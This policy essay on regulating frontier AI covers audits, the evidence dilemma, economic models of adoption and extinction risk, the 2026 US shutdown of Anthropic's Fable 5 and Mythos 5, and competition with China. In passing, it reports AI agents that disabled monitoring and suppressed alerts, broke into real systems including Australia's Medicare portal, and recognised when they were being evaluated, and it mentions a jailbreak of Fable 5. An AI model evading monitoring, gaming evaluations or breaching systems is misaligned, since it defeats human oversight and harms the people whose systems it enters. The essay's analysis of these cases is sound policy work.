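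A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score corresponds to picking out the test 83% of the time when shown one record of each kind, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the model and people did better when the record showed an agent at work, which is the setting of most of the 2026 incidents. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well over a year old, and newer models are probably better at this. A clean result is less reassuring when a model can recognise the test, although recognising it doesn't mean that the model will cheat.

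Auditors could instead study records of what models do in ordinary work, but those records may be incomplete too. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's suit. Auditors would therefore need logs that the agents can't alter, and a way to check that the logs are complete.

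Auditors can miss rare behaviour even with perfect records. In its first search, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real systems in about one test run in 23,500. If the runs are independent and equally risky, an auditor who repeated 1,000 of them would have only a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. A skilled auditor can do better by looking for conditions that make such behaviour likely, such as a supposedly isolated machine with a working internet connection.

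Skilled outsiders do find things, as METR and Redwood Research did in their pilot review of OpenAI, but few groups can do such work. King hopes that licensing will attract former AI company engineers, who have the necessary knowledge but may still own shares in their old employers. A regulator could make them sell the shares or bar them from auditing those companies, but either rule would leave fewer auditors available. Paying auditors from a central fund could attract more of them, since they could then make a living without pleasing the few companies that might hire them.

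## Whether to set rules early or wait for evidence

Audits and safety tests are still immature. That can justify waiting for better ones before writing rules, or requiring the existing ones now so that somebody starts collecting results. Scholars of technology have debated this kind of choice for decades, and AI makes it harder because models change within months while a law can take years.

### The dilemma of control

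David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's remedies. He wanted decisions about technology to be "corrigible", or easy to correct once they prove wrong, and society to keep several technical options open so that it didn't depend on one.

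A useful test for AI rules is how easily mistakes can be corrected. A legislature can repeal a requirement to publish a safety framework, and companies will have lost little more than the cost of writing it. A licensing agency is much harder to abolish, and nobody can take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. By this test, a mistaken disclosure rule does less lasting damage than a mistaken licensing system or a late response to a dangerous open model.

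*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that draws on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. Rich countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, but they did catch up. The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the delay causes no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible change.

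Control worked best when a new technology did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant; when engineers built precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation and nuclear power; and when the risk came from research rather than widespread use. It worked worst for newly identified causes of harm, for harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

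That last phrase also fits general-purpose AI. But until a developer releases a model's weights, frontier development resembles nuclear power in one helpful way. A few technically skilled organisations do it in a limited number of places, where a regulator could require redundant safeguards.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Models improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

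The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions two partial solutions to the problem of when to set rules. One is early-warning systems that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. The other is to make developers produce evidence of safety before they release a model, so that the company, rather than the public, bears the consequences when evidence is lacking.

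*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for highly capable AI, acknowledges that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It defers work on some other risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. Deferring that work depends on capabilities growing without large jumps, which the agenda predicts as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. It also warns that progress could accelerate. If it did, a legislature that needs two years to pass a bill could act too late even without a jump.

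### A learning period without new rules

In April 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked a House working group to consider a "learning period moratorium", in which Congress would block certain new federal, state and local AI rules for a limited time. Thierer expects this to give developers room to experiment, which he considers especially important for small firms and open-source projects. He also expects it to give policymakers time to test their predictions and find out which problems deserve a rule (Thierer, 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

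Existing law would still apply during the moratorium, including civil rights law, product recalls and rules against deceptive practices. At a minimum, Thierer wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He had some reason to fear hasty legislation, since state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. But most of these bills fail, and states have enacted only three frontier safety laws so far.

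Thierer cites two precedents for a learning period. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law kept federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the tax moratorium permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight provision is due to expire in 2028, 24 years after it began. A learning period can therefore outlast its purpose, as advocates of caution fear rules will. The risks also differed from those of AI. A bad decision about internet taxes costs a state some revenue, and passengers on a private spacecraft choose to board it, whereas a cyberattack or an epidemic would harm people who never used AI.

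The larger difficulty with a learning period is that outsiders can't see some of the evidence. They can notice when an AI hiring tool discriminates or a fraudster uses a chatbot, but not what an unreleased model does in a developer's tests. Most of the break-ins described earlier came to light because companies chose to search their own records. Bullock sees disclosure and incident reporting as ways to give government and the public the information they need to understand catastrophic risks. On that view, a learning period should include a disclosure duty, because disclosure produces the evidence that advocates of caution are waiting for.

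The federal government gave up one source of such evidence in January 2025, when President Trump's administration discarded a Biden-era scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) on powerful models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the scheme was designed to reveal the kind of risk that alarmed the same administration in June 2026. Nobody knows whether the reports would have changed what happened then, but officials lost about 17 months of possible practice in reading them.

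A defender of the moratorium could answer, perhaps rightly, that a reporting duty leads to heavier rules, because officials who collect frightening test results will want to act on them. Thierer himself has since become open to federal transparency duties, so the dispute over disclosure has shifted somewhat from whether anyone should require it to whether states may.

### An economic model of waiting and learning

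*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to study how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful.

1. Each industry can use an old, safe technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster.
2. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. At the start, society puts the chance of this at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average.
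3. When it arrives, every industry using the new technology tries to go back, but half of them can't.
4. The more capable the technology has become, the more damage it does.

Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 quiet years, the initial 20% has fallen to about 8%. An industry should switch to the new technology once

G > b × r × k × H

G is the extra output from switching now, and b is the current belief that a disaster is coming. r is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5%), k is the chance of being unable to switch back (50%), and H is the total future loss for an industry that cannot switch back.

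Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with damages of one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. For an industry whose damages would be three times its output, the formula gives a wait of about 35 years in the first case and 48 in the second.

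There are two reasons a better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems. Damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology can do more of it. And when the gains are growing quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they count only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the industries where it could most harm the public aren't always the ones where adopters themselves would suffer. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on having no rules. It lets low-risk industries use the technology freely but makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

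Several of the assumptions can reverse or weaken these results:

- If every industry could always go back, k would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology produced more.
- If the damages were smaller than the technology's output, a faster-growing technology should spread faster, though still gradually.
- If using AI taught society about its dangers, it could make sense to try it early in a few industries. The basic model assumes that people learn at the same speed however widely they use it.
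- If rules could prevent misuse, faster adoption could become the better choice.

These results apply only to adoption. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the results are not evidence for or against a pause in training. They also leave out harm from a developer's tests of an unreleased AI system. The sandbox is closer to the industry-by-industry approach that Thierer prefers than to a law on frontier developers, although he would object to a ban imposed before any harm had occurred.

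The model also leaves out disclosure, but a year without a known disaster is reassuring only if the public would have heard about one. If half of all disasters stayed hidden, 20 quiet years would lower the initial 20% to only about 15%. Someone who wants hospitals and banks to adopt AI quickly therefore has a reason to support incident reporting, because it makes the absence of reported incidents stronger evidence of safety.

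### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether society should use AI at all if it might kill everyone. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by g = 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000, about six times average yearly consumption. Society should continue for another year as long as

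v × δ ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. With v at 6 and δ at 1%, the cost is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. At 2%, the cost is 12%, and it should stop at once.

How long society should continue using AI at a 1% annual risk depends on how much people value getting richer. The value of life relative to consumption, v, rises as consumption grows, and society should stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, v rises slowly, and society would use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead levels off towards a ceiling, one version of the formula is v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. In that case v reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after 4.5 years and at a total risk of about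 4%.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction at once, and AI may also lengthen lives. The table gives the largest risk that society should accept.

| How satisfaction changes with wealth | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds almost the same amount | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| It levels off | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
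| It levels off faster | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If satisfaction levels off as people get richer, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Medical progress justifies a larger risk because it lets people live longer. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 10% and agree on everything else could still disagree about using AI if only one of them expects it to cure most diseases.

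Jones calls the yearly risks in his model "completely made up", so it can't be used to decide whether to stop. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction worse. He leaves out safety research, but notes that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. An extension written for effective altruists adds the option of a pause to the model in *The AI Dilemma*. After a coding error in the extension was corrected in August 2025, its results showed that pauses were optimal in some cases.

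This model is about developing and using dangerous AI, not about publishing documents, but it does show that better information about the risk would be extremely valuable. Raising the risk, δ, from 1% to 2% can change the optimal period of use from 40 years to none. No existing test is nearly precise enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and a disclosure law wouldn't change that by itself.

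### How the government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government had to decide how to respond to a possible danger without a law for the purpose. On 2 June it had published an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. According to Bullock, the order called for the National Security Agency to lead voluntary testing of frontier models' cyber capabilities before release. One critic quoted by Just Security said the order "drew the right map" but did not make the framework binding.

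Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon had reportedly found one in Fable 5, and its chief executive raised it with the White House. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find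 them too.

Each account is plausible. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from raising a false alarm. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic over military use of Claude. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions a third explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The government published no test that would show which explanation is correct.

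### Whether the law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

The published letter looked weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter didn't say what military-intelligence use the models made possible. A second provision lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

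It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Handing over model weights would probably qualify. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, and under a 2016 Commerce Department rule, potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered such access.

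The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the export rules already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the government's theory.

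The order came without a published threshold, a hearing or a report by expert evaluators. Anthropic got it lifted through private talks. Fable 5 returned after nearly three weeks with stricter safeguards that, according to Londoño, pass requests to weaker models more often. The stricter safeguards may have fixed a serious flaw, or Anthropic may have accepted unnecessary limits to get its product back.

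The shutdown may also have made some people less safe, because allied governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost access to it overnight.

### How both sides used the episode

Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control, compared the order to the Food and Drug Administration telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. A company can plan around a slow approval process, but not around an unexplained recall that could come at any time. The newsletter predicted that developers would hold back new models as a result.

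Thierer blamed Anthropic for having "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but still called the order a major escalation in the politicisation of AI.

Bullock leaves open whether the shutdown was justified, but argues that the government was unprepared, used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He concludes that Congress needs to pass a law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which favours oversight, makes a similar criticism. It says dangerous models probably need government control, but calls the shutdown the worst version of a licensing system.

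The episode moved some advocates of caution and some supporters of minimum requirements towards demanding a federal statute, though for different reasons. Chilson mainly wants it to restrain officials, while Bullock also wants it to build the government's expertise before the next crisis.

### Freedom or improvised control

For several years, developers released one frontier model after another under no federal rules, and no federal agency stopped them. That changed about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. The lack of a law seems to have left developers free only until officials became frightened.

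One episode can't establish this as a general pattern, especially when the government was already feuding with Anthropic. If hostility was the motive, officials might have found a way to punish the company under almost any law. But OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration, also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer, reportedly at the White House's request.

A disclosure law alone wouldn't have prevented the shutdown. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties were already in force, and a model card published on the day of release can't show how serious a later jailbreak is. Better testing capacity could have helped much more, because government experts could have repeated Amazon's attack and checked whether GPT-5.5 had the same weakness, the main fact in dispute. This is the best argument for preparing early, as the "radical optionality" strategy recommends.

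A statute could also have limited what officials did, depending on its details. A shutdown of nearly three weeks would have been within the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit, but the Secretary of Commerce would have had to declare an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. Under ARI's 72-hour limit, the government would have had to go to court or let the order lapse.

Officials might also be tempted to use a clear legal power more often than an awkward one that invites lawsuits. That is a good reason to make the power narrow, but the government has shown that it will act even without clear legal authority.

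Congress doesn't need to write every part of a law at once. Nobody yet knows enough to write a lasting technical definition of a safe model, and any definition written now would probably need to be rewritten soon. Congress doesn't need that definition to decide who may suspend a model, what evidence they must show, how long an order lasts and where a company can appeal. It could settle those questions and require disclosure now, then set technical standards when there is better evidence for them.

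## Whether minimum rules weaken a country against China

Even a rule that costs little to follow could do harm if it let a more dangerous developer abroad take the lead. Thierer (2025) told Congress that the United States needs a national framework to have the computing capabilities for an "AI Cold War" with China. He said a patchwork of state rules would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot". CSIS says this concern is central to the Trump administration's AI policy, which aims to win the race with China by removing burdensome rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

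One argument against minimum rules is that if American developers slow down, the most powerful systems will still arrive, only slightly later, from developers who are less careful or who answer to a hostile government. Courts, journalists and voters can put pressure on an American company, but few outsiders can check a Chinese one. On this view, a law could raise the total risk even if it made every American company safer.

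The objection that minimum rules would weaken the United States against China is correct only if the rules cause a delay, the delay is large compared with the American lead, Chinese developers don't slow down too, and an American lead makes the world safer. In his testimony, Thierer focuses on the number of state bills (over 1,000 at the time) and their conflicting definitions. He doesn't estimate how many weeks any of the bills would delay a developer.

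### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. This is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because many of the best open models are Chinese and the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap more directly, but only for two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. It found them four to seven months behind the frontier and warned against generalizing from the result.

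Both estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, and a company in either country may have a better model that it hasn't released. A developer that trains its model to do well on popular tests will also seem closer to the frontier than it is.

The gap in computing hardware may be much larger. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, however. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

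### How much of the lead a rule would use up

The table compares the delay each kind of duty might cause with a four-month lead. Nobody has measured these delays.

| Duty | Delay to a release | Share of a four-month lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and transparency report | 0 to 3 days | Up to 2% | Estimate; a company can publish on the day of release |
| Reporting incidents | None | 0% | Estimate; a report needn't hold up a release |
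| Regular audit | 0 to 7 days | Up to 6% | Estimate; the auditor works alongside the developers |
| Audit that must finish before release | 14 to 30 days | 11% to 25% | Estimate |
| Government approval | 30 to 90 days | 25% to 74% | Estimate, using the maximum review periods in the June 2026 executive order and its earlier draft |

A 90-day approval delay would use up 42% of a seven-month lead. The delay would be shorter if officials tested a model while the developer was finishing its own tests, and much longer if the agency had a backlog. The competition argument is therefore a serious objection to licensing but a very weak one to disclosure.

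A late release also doesn't necessarily slow research, because the developer can keep using the model internally. A rule that slows research is more dangerous to the lead because the loss accumulates. If a rule slows American progress by a fraction s and China's pace stays the same, the lead shrinks each year by

12 × s months

If rules slowed research by 1%, a country would lose about four days a year, and a four-month lead would last 33 years; a 10% slowdown would erase the lead in a little over three years. A duty that adds $1.5 million to the cost of a model worth hundreds of millions seems unlikely to slow research by even 1%. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one could slow research by far more than 10%, if AI is doing much of the research.

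California's SB 53 provides a limited test. In the law's first nine months, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If the law slowed any of these releases, the effect was too small for outsiders to see. The delays that made news came from companies' own pauses and from the federal government's improvised restrictions.

Supporters of the competition argument can still argue that disclosure requirements will ratchet up into approval requirements. That is a reason to oppose approval requirements, or to write limits into the disclosure rule, but the risk of a stricter rule later doesn't make publishing a document take longer now.

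### Whether Chinese developers would keep going

Some Chinese progress may depend on American releases. For example, a laboratory can't copy an American model by distillation until it can use that model. Suppose a Chinese company needs four months after each American release to match it. A 30-day delay to the American release would also delay the Chinese copy by 30 days, and the lead would stay at four months. A company that relied entirely on its own research would gain the full 30 days. Chinese companies probably fall somewhere between these two cases, so the table is more likely to overstate the lost lead than to understate it.

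Access to chips could easily matter more than any disclosure law. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The United States still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, although Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. A government that wants to protect its lead can therefore slow its rival without exempting its own companies from safety rules.

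### The rules Chinese developers face at home

China already requires more before a public launch than any American state does. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Under these measures, providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for regulators to accept the registration before they launch a chatbot, so the system works much like licensing.

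A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, and the company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover them all. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

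Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says. They include political content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties.

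The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own research therefore has no duties under them, whereas SB 53 at least requires a large developer to give the state a summary of the risks of internal use.

Chinese developers are regulated, but they largely lack binding duties on catastrophic risk like those in California or the EU. They came within months of the leading American models while needing official approval for their public chatbots. This is only weak evidence that requiring approval does little to slow developers, because they might have come closer without it, and testing a chatbot's answers is much simpler than testing for dangerous capabilities.

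### Whether American state laws reach Chinese models

The state laws don't exempt foreign companies. California's law defines a frontier developer by the model the company trains, and New York's RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state. A Chinese company with enough revenue and a large enough model would have the same duties as OpenAI if it offered that model to New Yorkers.

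However, efficient Chinese models can fall far below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for its R1 system, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3% of the state threshold and a third of the EU's. V3 dates from 2024, and newer Chinese models may have used much more computing power.

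Open weights create another gap, because an American company that downloads a Chinese model and sells access to it hasn't trained the model, so it isn't a frontier developer under California's and New York's definitions. Only the Chinese company could have duties, and a state would struggle to collect a $1 million fine from a company with no assets in the United States. American developers therefore bear some costs that their Chinese competitors avoid, even in the American market. These costs are tiny for a large company, but legislators could reduce the unfairness by placing some duties on whoever hosts a powerful model.

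### The dialogue between the two governments

A rule reduces a country's lead less if its rival accepts a similar one. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

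Neither statement commits any developer to anything. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary didn't mention that subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments haven't said who would staff the channel or which incidents it would cover.

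Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent had led the first round of the dialogue in September and that the second would take place on 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a second round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

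The incident channel depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal system for frontier models. OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal. If an OpenAI agent had instead entered a Chinese hospital's network, the US government might have had nothing to send through the channel for weeks, while Chinese officials tried to work out whether their country was under attack. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about this risk of mistaking an incident for an attack.

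China has a similar gap. Its national rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators no more than four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. But the rules appear to apply to the operator of the network that is harmed, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American system might have no duty to report it.

In a 2026 Caixin commentary on US-China AI talks, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The United States would have little to offer in that discussion if it had no requirements of its own. It could instead hold back rules and offer to adopt them in return for Chinese ones, which is a reasonable tactic if the rules are burdensome. But this makes little sense for disclosure rules, because the United States would give up little by adopting them first.

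### Whether an American lead makes the world safer

Bessent calls the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A lead helps if defenders get the best models first and use the time to repair their systems. It can also let the leading company test more carefully without being overtaken, but a company that always needs to protect its lead never takes that opportunity.

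The effect on total risk depends on how much safer the American developer is. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the leading country can cause a disaster, and let x be the chance that China leads. The yearly risk is

(1 − x) × A + x × B

where A is the risk when America leads and B is the risk when China does. If A is 1%, B is 3% and x is 10%, the total is 1.2%. A rule that halves A reduces the total as long as x stays below 28%. If B is 10%, the rule has to keep x below about 15%. And if the rule lowers A by only a hundredth, with B at 3%, x can rise only from 10% to about 10.4% before the rule does more harm than good.

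A weak rule is therefore worth having only if it barely reduces America's lead over China, which is probably true of disclosure requirements. A licensing system could reduce the lead much more, so it would have to make American models much safer to be worth having.

Nobody knows A or B. Chinese companies scored worse than the leading American ones on the Future of Life Institute's index, which suggests that B is higher. But most of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 involved American companies' agents, perhaps because those companies have the most capable models or disclose more. The formula also omits what many supporters of the competition argument fear most, which is that the Chinese government will use AI to gain military or political power over other countries. For them, a lead is valuable even if American and Chinese developers are equally careful.

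### What theft or an accident could cost

Poor safety can also shrink a country's lead. OpenAI paused training twice after incidents in 2026, for 25 days in total. That is about a fifth of a four-month lead, and far longer than publishing a framework could plausibly take. The pauses set OpenAI back by less than 25 days because other work continued. Publishing a framework might not have prevented the incidents, so the comparison supports monitoring more than disclosure.

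A serious accident could delay a country's AI development by years. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades. Rising costs had already reduced orders, so the accident explains only part of the decline.

Theft could remove the lead overnight. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems while he was working with Chinese technology companies. There is no publicly confirmed case of China stealing the weights of a leading American model. Suppose, though, that the yearly chance of such a theft is 10% and that a security rule prevents one theft in five. With a lead of 122 days, the rule would save an expected

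10% × 20% × 122 ≈ 2.4 days

of lead each year. The rule would therefore protect the lead as long as it slowed American progress by less than about 0.7%.

CSIS found that nearly all the laws, bills and codes it compared require some protection of model weights. Even the administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by attacking red tape, calls for preventing the theft of American models. But the state laws let each company choose its level of security. They also allow redactions in published frameworks, because detailed descriptions of security could help a thief. A federal security standard would do more to protect the U.S. lead over China than the current disclosure requirements do.

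The evidence on trust is the thinnest. CSIS suggests that federal legislation could, in theory, increase confidence in American technology abroad. The Medicare breach led Australia to plan its own AI regulator, and the June shutdown showed allied governments that they could lose access to an American model within hours. Either event could push foreign customers towards open Chinese models, but no public data show that they have switched.
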